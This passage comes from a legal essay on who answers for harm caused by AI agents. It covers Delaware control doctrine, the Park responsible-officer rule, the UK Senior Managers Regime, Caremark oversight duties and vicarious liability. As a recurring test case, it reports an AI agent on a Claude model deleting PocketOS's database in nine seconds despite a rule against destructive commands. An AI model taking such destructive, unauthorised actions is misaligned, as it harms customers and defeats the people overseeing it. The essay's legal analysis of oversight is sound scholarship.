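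Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so section 144 gives one way to classify the trust and the founders. The trust seems to be a controlling stockholder because it has the right to choose a majority of the board. The founders' 50.1% does not settle whether they are one too, since the statutory test is based on votes in the election of directors, and the trust elects most directors. A judge who takes the functional approach would have less trouble classifying the founders. They can decide most stockholder votes, and one of them is the chief executive, so the judge could well find that they control some transactions even though they cannot choose the board.

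*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats the filing as showing who controls Anthropic's AI model. In one sense it does, because the people who run Anthropic decide how to train Claude, who may use it and for what. But founders and trustees act through directors, managers and engineers, and they affect an agent mostly through decisions made months earlier. No founder or trustee could have intervened during the nine seconds in which an agent running on a Claude model deleted PocketOS's database.

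Control of a company is power over its people and policies. A parent can have complete control of a subsidiary without knowing about any particular act, which is why the courts in *Bestfoods* and *Okpabi* required something more before a parent could be held liable. By contrast, an employee who approves an AI agent's requests may decide whether a particular deletion goes ahead but have no influence over how many agents the company runs.

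The duties of a controlling stockholder also protect other investors. A car rental business that lost its bookings could not sue Anthropic's founders for breaching these duties, even if they clearly controlled the company. Directors have a separate duty to oversee the company's legal risks, but they also owe that duty to the company. Company law's methods are therefore more useful for supervising AI than the duties it imposes.

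### Borrowing the methods

Under a functional test, a court would ask who could actually direct what an agent did. It would look at who set the agent's permissions and goal, who could change its instructions, who decided how many agents each supervisor would watch, and whether anyone had ever complied when a supervisor asked for fewer. McCormick's distinction would also help, because a manager may have general control of a group of agents while the supervisor controls one action awaiting her approval.

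Testing for control of a single transaction is risky when applied to people who supervise AI agents. The finding about Musk's pay plan reflected his power throughout Tesla, but a court that looked only at the moment of approval would tend to find that whoever approved the agent's action was in control. She would then become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over. A court should therefore ask how the supervisor came to have that decision and on what terms. That takes evidence, and the answer would be hard to predict, as lawyers who advise on the securities definition of control have found for decades.

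A threshold would be more predictable, but there is no obvious equivalent of a share of the votes. One candidate is the time a supervisor has for each decision. A legislature could provide that a supervisor does not legally control an agent's action if she had less than a minute to review it. It would have to decide whether this rule protects the company or only the supervisor. If the rule protected the company, the company might give its supervisors fifty seconds to avoid liability, just as a stockholder who wants to avoid Delaware's duties can stop buying at 33%. The company would gain nothing by rushing a supervisor if the rule protected only her and left the company responsible.

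A legislature could also use a threshold as a presumption. Another section of Delaware's corporation statute, on takeovers, presumes that someone with 20% of the votes has control unless evidence shows otherwise. A similar rule might presume that a supervisor had no real control if she was responsible for more than, say, ten agents. The company could rebut this by proving that its agents made only a few simple requests a day.

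The burden of proof may be the most useful rule to borrow. Delaware places it on a controller who stands on both sides of a deal, partly because outside stockholders have little chance of discovering how the board negotiated. Someone injured by an AI agent is in a similar position, since the user and the deployer hold the records of what the agent did and what the supervisor saw. The law could require the company that ran the agent to prove that its supervision was adequate. A company that had kept no records would then lose a case it would win under the ordinary rule.

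An individual supervisor should not bear that burden, because she may have no access to the records, especially if the company has dismissed her. A company also should not be able to meet the burden just by showing that a human approved the action. In *Kahn v. Lynch*, the committee approved the sale to Alcatel, but the court gave that approval no weight because the committee was not free to refuse.

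### The two test cases

PocketOS chose the agent's task and could end its work, so it had general control on a functional view. Cursor's maker also had some control through the agent's standing instructions. Nobody controlled the deletion in the way Musk controlled his pay plan, because no human proposed it or pushed it through. *Bestfoods* is more helpful because it focuses on the activity that caused the harm, which here was the handling of access tokens and backups. PocketOS created the token, while Railway decided what the token could do and let the command take effect at once. On this test, Railway was closer to the harm than Anthropic. The reasoning in *Vedanta* would count against Cursor's maker if it had told customers that Cursor blocked destructive commands.

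If a rule modelled on section 20(a) applied to AI agents, PocketOS would be liable to the car rental businesses unless it had a defence. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, it would have to prove that it maintained and enforced a reasonable system of supervision. PocketOS had a written rule against destructive commands, but Crane describes nothing that would have enforced it. If the businesses had to prove culpable participation, they would probably lose, because nobody at PocketOS took part in the deletion.

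On a formal view, the employee with forty agents was in control. The action needed only her approval, so she had all of the votes. On a functional view, the company had general control because it decided how many agents to run. Whether she controlled the harmful action depends on whether she was free to refuse or delay it. If she would have lost her job for letting the queue grow, she resembles the committee that negotiated with Alcatel.

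The company would have the burden of proving that thirty seconds was enough to review this request. It could try to protect itself by moving the agents and the employee into a subsidiary with little money. The parent would then be safest if it left the subsidiary entirely alone. If it set the thirty-second limit itself, or sent its own managers to run the queue, the injured person could argue, relying on *Vedanta*, that the parent owed her a duty of care.

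## Officers who answer for what they could have prevented

The rules on controlling stockholders and parent companies rarely single out the manager whose decision led to the harm. Other rules do, because they hold individuals inside an organisation responsible for harm they had the authority to prevent. Like command responsibility, these rules can apply to someone who gave no order and was not present. They differ in what a prosecutor, regulator or stockholder must prove, and in how far up the organisation they apply.

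### Dotterweich and Park

Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Federal prosecutors charged the company and its president and general manager, Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeals court reversed his conviction because it thought an individual could be guilty only if he ran the company as his alter ego.

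The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction in 1943 and restated its reasons in *United States v. Park* (1975). The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects people who have little means of protecting themselves against bad food and medicine, and Congress had dropped the usual requirement of "awareness of some wrongdoing". Since a company can act only through individuals, anyone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" could be guilty. The justices thought it too treacherous to define which employees this covered, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to be sensible.

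Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore, including mouse pellets in the room where meat was hanging. After a second letter, Park asked the company's vice-president for legal affairs what was happening and learned that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents.

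Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The prosecution has a case if it shows that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It need not prove that he knew about the rodents or took part in storing the food. The jury must find that he had authority over the conditions in question, which being president does not establish by itself. An officer also has a duty to put measures in place that will prevent violations.

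The letter about Philadelphia undermined Park's reliance on his subordinates. Largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, so he had reason to know that his system of delegation wasn't working. The same reasoning would make it hard for an executive to justify relying on a method of supervising AI agents in one department after it had failed in another.

### The defence of impossibility

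The Act requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", but not what is "objectively impossible". An officer can therefore argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to do so.

Park never asked the judge to instruct the jury on this defence, but the Supreme Court suggested why it might have failed. Even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to prevent or quickly remedy basic sanitary failures in 16 warehouses, so impossibility has to be judged for the specific measure in question.

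This distinction is useful for AI agents. No executive can check every command that forty agents issue, and a court should not expect one to. But an executive can reduce the number of agents, withdraw their permission to delete records, or hire more people to review their requests. The defence would be much stronger for an employee who has no say in these decisions and receives more requests than she can read.

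An officer who did not know what his company's AI agents could reach may still have had the power to find out and to restrict them. To argue that he was powerless, he would need to show that no measure within his authority would have worked.

### Prison for the DeCosters

Strict rules are easier to accept when the penalty is a $250 fine than when it is prison, as it was in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter ran its operations. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, although the government had not identified anyone at the company who knew that the eggs it sold were contaminated. The judge sentenced each man to three months in prison.

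The DeCosters argued that the Constitution did not allow imprisonment without a guilty mind. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld their sentences by two votes to one. The majority said the two men were being imprisoned for their own failure to prevent the contamination, and that they knew or should have known about the risks on their farms.

Justice Murphy raised this objection at the doctrine's start, dissenting in *Dotterweich* on the ground that guilt is personal. He later dissented in Yamashita's case as well. Justice Stewart's dissent in *Park* is narrower. He accepted that an officer could be guilty of failing to take care, but objected that the trial judge had told the jury to convict if Park had a "responsible relation" to the situation, without explaining what that meant. In effect, Stewart wrote, the jury was told to find Park guilty if it concluded that he was guilty.

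The majority replied that nobody has to run a food company. People who volunteer for authority over products that affect public health can expect demanding duties, and the defence of impossibility protects people who could not have prevented the harm. This is a good answer for a chief executive but less convincing for a junior employee, whose only authority may be a button that her employer discourages her from pressing. *Dotterweich* relies on prosecutors' good sense not to charge her, which is weak protection when the person nearest the harm is also the easiest to convict.

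### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires firms to identify who is responsible before anything goes wrong. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most authorised financial firms. A firm assigns the key areas of its business to named senior managers, who need the regulator's approval, and records in a Statement of Responsibilities what each answers for.

Under *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can take action against a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement while she was responsible for managing the relevant activity, and she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. The result is a regulatory penalty, not a criminal conviction.

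Parliament originally placed the burden of proof on senior managers, who would have had to show that they had taken reasonable steps. The government abandoned this in October 2015, according to CMS Law-Now's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime extension to all FS sectors* (2015). The regulator now has to prove every element. That is fairer to the manager, and it hinders a regulator less than it would a private plaintiff because a regulator can demand the firm's records.

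Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services News and Views Issue 50* explains to fund managers that the main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), considers how a firm operated and allocated responsibilities in practice, as well as its organisation chart. A firm therefore cannot avoid the regime by drawing a misleading chart. If the chart puts one executive in charge of AI agents but another decides how many the firm runs, the FCA can look at the second executive.

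There is no separate senior manager role for AI, and the regulators have told Parliament that they do not want one. In *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime decisions made AI*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the head of operations, who usually runs the firm's technology, and on the chief risk officer. But it doubts that the manager in charge of insurance claims could avoid responsibility by blaming either of them if an AI tool mishandled claims.

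It is less clear what steps are reasonable. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who is advised that an AI tool will sometimes behave unexpectedly, but approves it after it performs well in a pilot. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable.

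Much would depend on what the manager did next. With 10,000 customers, a 5% failure rate means 500 people suffer serious harm, and a manager who was checking results should notice long before all 500 had been harmed. Even if the manager's decision was reasonable after the pilot, keeping to it can become unreasonable once complaints arrive.

### Decisions that nobody can trace

The FCA's board asked for a review of how AI could change retail finance, and the FCA published it in July 2026. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have in relation to an AI system. An operator uses the system as a tool, and a collaborator works alongside it. In the consultant role, the system makes recommendations and the person decides. An approver authorises actions the system has prepared, and an observer monitors a system that acts by itself within set limits.

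Mills concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three arrangements. It is harder to apply when people only approve, and harder still when they only observe. He warns that the regulator may be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party" for an AI system's decisions. The responsible individuals may also be unable to exercise meaningful human control.

The regime exists to name a manager responsible for every important activity, and there would still be a named manager when an agent makes the decisions. But there might be nobody who actually shaped a decision, or no proof that the named manager failed to do something a reasonable manager would have done. Suppose an agent refuses a thousand loans for a reason nobody can reconstruct. The FCA would know who was responsible for lending, but it would still have to identify the step that manager should have taken.

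The firms that responded to Mills wanted to keep the regime but asked for clearer guidance on reasonable steps. He recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate those steps, and that firms test their systems both before and after deployment. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had already asked the FCA to publish guidance on senior managers' accountability for AI by the end of that year. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* plans to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". Those aims can conflict if cutting paperwork means a firm no longer records who decided how its agents would be supervised.

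Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation assumes the responsible people know the risks and can control them. An agent weakens both assumptions, because it chooses its own steps and the companies that built it hold much of the relevant knowledge. Reed and colleagues conclude that a firm should use technical means to restrict what an agent can do, because a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough.

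Reed and colleagues also point out that careful monitoring creates evidence that a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that monitors very little can plead ignorance. The duty to take reasonable steps partly corrects this problem. A senior manager who never asked for reports on her department's agents has probably failed to take an obvious step, so her ignorance helps the FCA's case. She would have a better excuse if a supplier had concealed a defect that no reasonable check would have found.

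Another response is to hold the company responsible instead of an individual. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* observes that thousands of people may contribute to an AI company's processes, and discusses an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", in which courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices, so nobody has to find a guilty employee. This suits cases where the fault was collective. But if one executive rejected a request for more reviewers in order to save money, a rule that applies only to the company lets that executive escape liability.

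### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors of a Delaware company have a duty to oversee its risks. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that paid around $250 million after allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. The Court of Chancery said directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either failure is a breach of the duty of loyalty, so stockholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

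For years almost every such claim failed before trial, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company's managers handled food safety and followed the official rules, but its board had no committee on the subject and did not regularly discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company whose main product was ice cream.

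In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster, the judge who favours a functional test of corporate control, ruled in the *McDonald's* case that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Stockholders alleged that the company's global head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that an officer must gather information about the area he runs and report serious warnings to his superiors. To establish a breach, stockholders must still show bad faith. About five weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem, even if imperfectly.

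A board that reads a quarterly report on its AI agents and asks a few questions will therefore probably avoid liability, even if the supervision is poor. A written policy that nobody implements is riskier. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this "policy washing" and warns of liability for misleading the public. Such a policy could also help stockholders argue that the directors never tried to monitor anything.

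*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) argues that the safety of AI products is becoming mission-critical. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user. According to the paper, once juries treat a product's design as unreasonably dangerous, directors have to monitor the danger and cannot dismiss it as an ordinary business risk. This is plausible for a company whose main product is an AI system, but much less so for a manufacturer that uses a few agents to process invoices.

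The same work reports that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a chatbot that allegedly fostered psychological dependency, have named officers as defendants on the theory from *McDonald's*. They allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. If that is true, it is the kind of ignored warning the duty covers. But officers owe this duty to the company, so a user's family will find it harder to rely on than a stockholder would.

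### Who chose the number

Suppose a department manager assigned one employee to watch forty agents. The next table shows whether each rule applies to the manager or the employee.

| Rule | The manager who chose the number | The employee who watched the agents | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer | Yes, with authority to prevent the violation | Possibly, if she had real power to prevent it | None |
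| Senior Managers Regime | Yes, if a senior manager; otherwise a superior may answer | Not under this duty | None, but a failure to take reasonable steps |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Only if an officer or director | No | Bad faith |

The American doctrine could apply to both the manager and the employee. *Park* refers to people with responsibility and "power commensurate with that responsibility", which describes the manager better than the employee. But a prosecutor may charge either one without charging the other. The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez, under a different law, suggests that the employee is more exposed.

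Of these rules, the Senior Managers Regime is the best at holding the people above the employee responsible. The firm has to assign responsibility in advance to someone senior enough to change the budget, and the FCA can compare that assignment with what happened in practice. If the department manager is too junior to count as a senior manager, the executive above has to explain why nobody questioned the number. The employee may still be subject to separate conduct rules, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) describes as basic standards of good conduct for staff. The FCA can discipline people who fall short of them.

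Delaware law can hold directors and officers liable for failures of oversight, but it seldom would when a company has assigned one employee to supervise forty agents. That is a bad system, but *Caremark* mainly covers having no system or ignoring the one in place. Appointing the employee may even help the directors, because they can cite it as evidence that they tried.

### Where the rules do not apply

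The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only where a statute makes the underlying harm an offence. Food and drug law does this, and the federal Clean Water Act expressly covers responsible corporate officers, but no comparable statute deals with AI agents in general. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) suggests extending the doctrine to executives who oversee AI systems used for compliance. It describes their liability as vicarious, which omits the most important limit in *Park*, that the officer must have had the power to prevent the violation.

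The Senior Managers Regime covers only authorised financial firms, so a software company that sells an agent to a bank does not need a senior manager who answers for the agent. The regime also leaves out some businesses within finance. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the Treasury has consulted on bringing in appointed representatives, which sell financial products under another firm's authorisation.

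None of these rules covers a private person who lets an agent manage her email or savings, because she has no organisation above or below her. The American doctrine does not exempt small companies, but in a company of three people the officer, the user and the supervisor are often the same person, so there may be nobody more senior to hold responsible. Delaware's duty has little effect where a founder owns all the shares, since no other stockholder can sue. The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to small firms too, but only for high-risk systems, and they bind the company instead of a named officer.

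### The two test cases

Neither food law nor the Senior Managers Regime applies to PocketOS. If a law modelled on *Park* made it an offence to lose customers' records, Crane would be the obvious defendant as the company's founder. He could say that he was powerless during the nine seconds, but a court would also ask about the months before. Someone with authority over the company could have kept a recent backup outside Railway, whatever the token could do, so Crane's ignorance of the token's reach would not show that preventing the loss was impossible.

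Under a duty like the one on senior managers, a regulator would have to prove that a reasonable person in Crane's position would have kept such a backup or checked the token. The backup would be easier to prove, because its value does not depend on knowing what an agent might do. A *Caremark* claim would probably fail even if PocketOS were a Delaware company with outside stockholders. Customer records are critical to its business, but it had backups and a rule against destructive commands, and relying on inadequate precautions is not bad faith.

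The result for the employee with forty agents depends on her employer's business. If it sells food and the action she approved sent contaminated products to shops, a prosecutor could charge the manager who decided how many agents she would supervise, and would not have to prove that the manager knew of the danger. The defence of impossibility would fail, because the manager could have used fewer agents or more reviewers. The employee would have a stronger impossibility defence, unless the approval request plainly described the danger or she was free to pause the agents while she checked.

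If her employer is a bank, the FCA would start with the senior manager responsible for the activity. It would have to prove that thirty seconds was too little for this kind of request and that a reasonable manager would have found out. Records of how quickly she approved requests would be good evidence. If her employer is a company outside any regulated sector, probably only the Delaware duty applies, and the directors would argue in their defense that a human approved every action.

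The person harmed would gain little directly from any of this. A criminal fine or a regulatory penalty does not compensate her, and damages for a breach of the Delaware duty go to the company that ran the agents.

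## The right to control in employment and agency

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This helps injured people get compensation, because an organisation with insurance is better able to pay than the individual who made the mistake. But someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber, is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence. Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by asking who has the right to control how the worker does the job.

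### Employees and contractors

An employer can choose careful people, train them and give them rules, and the prospect of liability gives it a reason to. It also profits from their work and can insure against accidents. A plumber runs his own business, chooses his own methods and can buy his own insurance, while his customer may know too little about plumbing to prevent a mistake. Control explains only part of the difference between the employer and the customer, since a large company could also insure against its contractors' mistakes.

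American courts often start from the Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. Its second edition, from 1958, lists ten factors, beginning with how far the employer may control the details of the work. The others include how much skill the job takes, who supplies the tools and the workplace, how long the job lasts, whether the worker is paid by the hour or by the job, and whether the work is part of the employer's regular business. A courier who drives a company's van on its routes, at hours it sets, is probably an employee even if her contract calls her a contractor.

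An employer's right to control a worker is enough to make the worker an employee, even if nobody uses it. The Restatement gives the example of a full-time cook, who is an employee even if everyone understands that the employer will not interfere with the cooking. This test is less demanding than effective control in command responsibility, which requires a real ability to prevent or punish crimes. An employer can be liable for a specialist whose work none of its managers understands. In a 2012 case about abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order, the UK Supreme Court said that employers often cannot direct how skilled staff do their jobs, and that the ability to direct what an employee does is what matters today.

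An employer is not liable for everything an employee does during the day. In *Storey v Ashton* (1869), a wine merchant's driver had made a delivery and was bringing back the empty bottles. Near the office, a clerk with him persuaded him to drive in another direction on the clerk's private errand, and the driver ran someone over. The merchant was not liable, because the two men had started a new journey that had nothing to do with the merchant's business.

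An employee who disobeys an instruction can still be acting within the scope of the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. His employer had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct other buses. The employer was still liable because the driver was doing its work, though in a way it had forbidden.

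### One worker, two controllers

When one business lends a worker to another, a court may have to decide which of them pays for his mistakes. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, and he testified that he took orders from nobody. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, even though its contract with the stevedores described the driver as their employee.

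English courts long assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a worker's mistake. The Court of Appeal abandoned this assumption in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005). A fitter's assistant had crawled through ducting, broken a sprinkler pipe and flooded a factory. Two firms each had a man present who could and should have stopped him, so the court made each firm pay half.

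Some American courts have treated a surgeon as the temporary employer of everyone in the operating room. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an obstetrician asked a hospital intern to look after a newborn. The intern was careless with the silver nitrate used to protect babies' eyes, and the baby lost the sight of one eye. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court compared a surgeon to the captain of a ship and held that a jury could hold the obstetrician liable for the intern's mistake. Pennsylvania's charitable hospitals were immune from such claims at the time, so the family might have recovered nothing without this rule.

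The doctrine became less necessary as hospitals lost their immunity. The Texas Supreme Court rejected it in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), a case about a sponge left inside a patient after nurses miscounted. A surgeon in Texas is liable for a nurse's mistake only if the nurse counts as the surgeon's employee for that task under the ordinary rules on borrowed employees.

The surgeon's liability is the nearest precedent for making an individual supervisor pay for someone else's mistakes. Supervisors who are themselves employees are usually not liable for the mistakes of the people they supervise. In *Stone v Cartwright* (1795), an English court held that the manager of a coal mine was not liable for the carelessness of the miners he had hired. The injured person could instead sue the miner who caused the harm or the owner of the mine.

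### Treating an AI agent like an employee

In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the "principal", and under the principal's control. An employee is one kind of agent. In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, and he thinks it would be perverse to lift that liability when the company replaces them with software, which is already cheaper.

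The Restatement's factors give this argument some support. The user of an AI agent can change its instructions or stop it at any time, gives it access to data and systems, and often uses it for regular business over a long period. The rule on unused rights also supports the argument, since a company that ignores its AI agents still has the right to direct them, just as the employer in the Restatement's example has the right to direct the cook. This helps answer the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that agency law would reward operators who fail to control their AI, because a principal is less likely to be liable for a more independent agent.

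The most serious difficulty is that vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone capable of committing one. Software has no legal duties, so it cannot be negligent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes that the Restatement allows only persons, including organisations with legal capacity, to be principals or agents. Spadaro's objection to treating a weapon as a subordinate is similar, but the problem is easier to overcome in vicarious liability because nobody would have to prove criminal intent. A legislature could make the test whether the act would have been negligent if a human had done it.

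An employer can also reward or dismiss an employee, but money and reputation do not motivate software. Kolt points out that programming an AI agent to value its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. He adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation, so incentives would not help much. Vicarious liability can still be useful, because it works mainly through its effect on the employer. A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent, restrict its access or buy a better one.

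The user's limited control over the agent's methods is harder to dismiss. A company that buys an agent can tell it what to do, but cannot retrain the model or see all of the deployer's instructions. The company resembles the plumber's customer, or the stevedores in *Mersey Docks*, who could tell the crane driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. On the reasoning in that case, the deployer might be liable. The UK Supreme Court's emphasis on what an employee does suggests liability for the user instead, because the user sets the task. *Viasystems* would allow a court to hold both liable.

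### Products, animals and risky agents

Kolt uses agency law as a guide to the questions that a new liability regime for AI agents should answer, rather than proposing to apply it to them directly. Under the Restatement, principals are liable for wrongs within an agent's authority and also for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Kolt thinks a similar negligence rule could cover those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would suit software better than vicarious liability does, because it concerns a person's or company's own carelessness. But he doubts that it should keep the usual limit to foreseeable harm, because AI agents are so unpredictable.

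Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, starts by comparing AI agents to products instead of employees. He finds that the agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. Opaque software can make it hard to prove what caused a harm, but courts already face this problem in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have responded to proper treatment. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. He also distinguishes victims by their control over the technology, since a driver chooses to use a self-driving car while a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved.

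The choice of analogy affects who pays when an AI agent causes harm but no human was careless. An employer pays for an employee's negligence even if the employer took every precaution, whereas the user of a machine normally pays only for using it carelessly. The manufacturer may face product liability, but only if the machine was defective. If an agent is treated as a machine, and it makes a mistake on a reasonable task without being defective, the victim may recover nothing.

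AI systems have no intentions, so a rule that depends on what the wrongdoer intended could excuse everyone involved. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should instead hold the people who build and use AI to objective standards, or presume that they intended the foreseeable results. They write, in a passage Kolt quotes, that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

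Suppose a company replaces a clerk with an AI agent, and the agent sends a customer's medical records to a stranger. A court could ask whether a reasonable clerk would have sent the records and, if not, hold the company liable without needing to decide what the agent knew.

Holding a company liable for an AI agent's mistakes because no competent clerk would have made them can seem harsh if the agent makes fewer mistakes than human clerks do. But if clerks carelessly send ten files in every thousand to the wrong person and the agent sends two, the company pays for two mistakes instead of ten, so it still gains by using the agent, and the two victims are compensated. The standard is harder to apply to work that no human has ever done, such as coordinating thousands of other agents, because there is no human clerk to compare the agent with.

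*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal based on the law on animals. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, and an AI that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull. Both have owners who can pay. An open model that thousands of developers have modified is more like a fox, and a dangerous system beyond anyone's control is like a wolf. An owner can be liable for a dog without anyone proving that the dog did wrong, so this analogy avoids the main problem with vicarious liability. It is less helpful for an employee whose job is to supervise forty AI agents.

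### The Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its draft statement of January 2026, and again in the final version of 7 July, that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI under English law, because an AI is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee misuses AI negligently. If an employee asks an AI tool to draft a letter, then reviews and sends it, Mondaq's *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool* treats the tool as an instrument and the letter as the employee's own conduct.

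The final statement adds a discussion of non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else. Employers must provide a safe system of work, for example, and hospitals must treat patients safely. The Taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if its decision to use AI was not negligent. This rule produces much the same result as vicarious liability, but it covers only a few relationships.

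For everyone else, the main question is negligence. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability also depends on how much supervision there was and how much there should have been. If nobody was at fault and no special rule applies, the victim bears the loss.

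Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the statement, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is always a user who decided to deploy the AI. That user is a possible defendant, but may not have been careless in deploying it. Lavy acknowledged that consultation responses had raised a possible gap where deployment was reasonable and harm still followed. The statement is not binding, and it reports that no case was found in which an English court had applied negligence to an AI failure.

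### Treating the agent's act as the user's own

Another route, direct attribution, treats what the AI agent did as the act of the person or company using it, much as a letter from a company's printer is the company's letter. This avoids the question of whether the agent itself did wrong.

This approach is most developed in contract law. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. Two parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the model law attributes each action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. A country may add an exception for unexpected actions. Under that exception, a buyer could not rely on an offer by a seller's agent to sell a £20,000 car for £2 if the seller could not reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer knew, or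 should have known, that it was a mistake. The model law deals only with contracts, so it would not help a pedestrian injured by an automated system.

Courts have reasoned similarly about statements by AI. Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, and in 2024 it argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. It attributed the chatbot's words to the airline because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it also found the airline at fault for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

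In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier reports that the court regarded them as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It rejected Google's argument that users could check the information. This rejection could matter for supervision, because a company might similarly argue that a human was supposed to catch its agent's mistakes. But a check by an employee differs from a check by a user, because the employee's approval can itself be a reason to attribute a statement to the company.

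The Taskforce makes a related point about defamation. Under its final statement, someone publishes an AI's words if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. They are more likely to meet this test if they review the output by hand first, or if they deliberately use AI to publish statements as part of a business. Human review could therefore increase a company's exposure to liability, as supervision can for a parent company, but a business that publishes AI output automatically could still be liable.

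Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has objected to descriptions of AI agents as "rogue". Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies claimed an AI had escaped human control, the records later showed that it had followed instructions.

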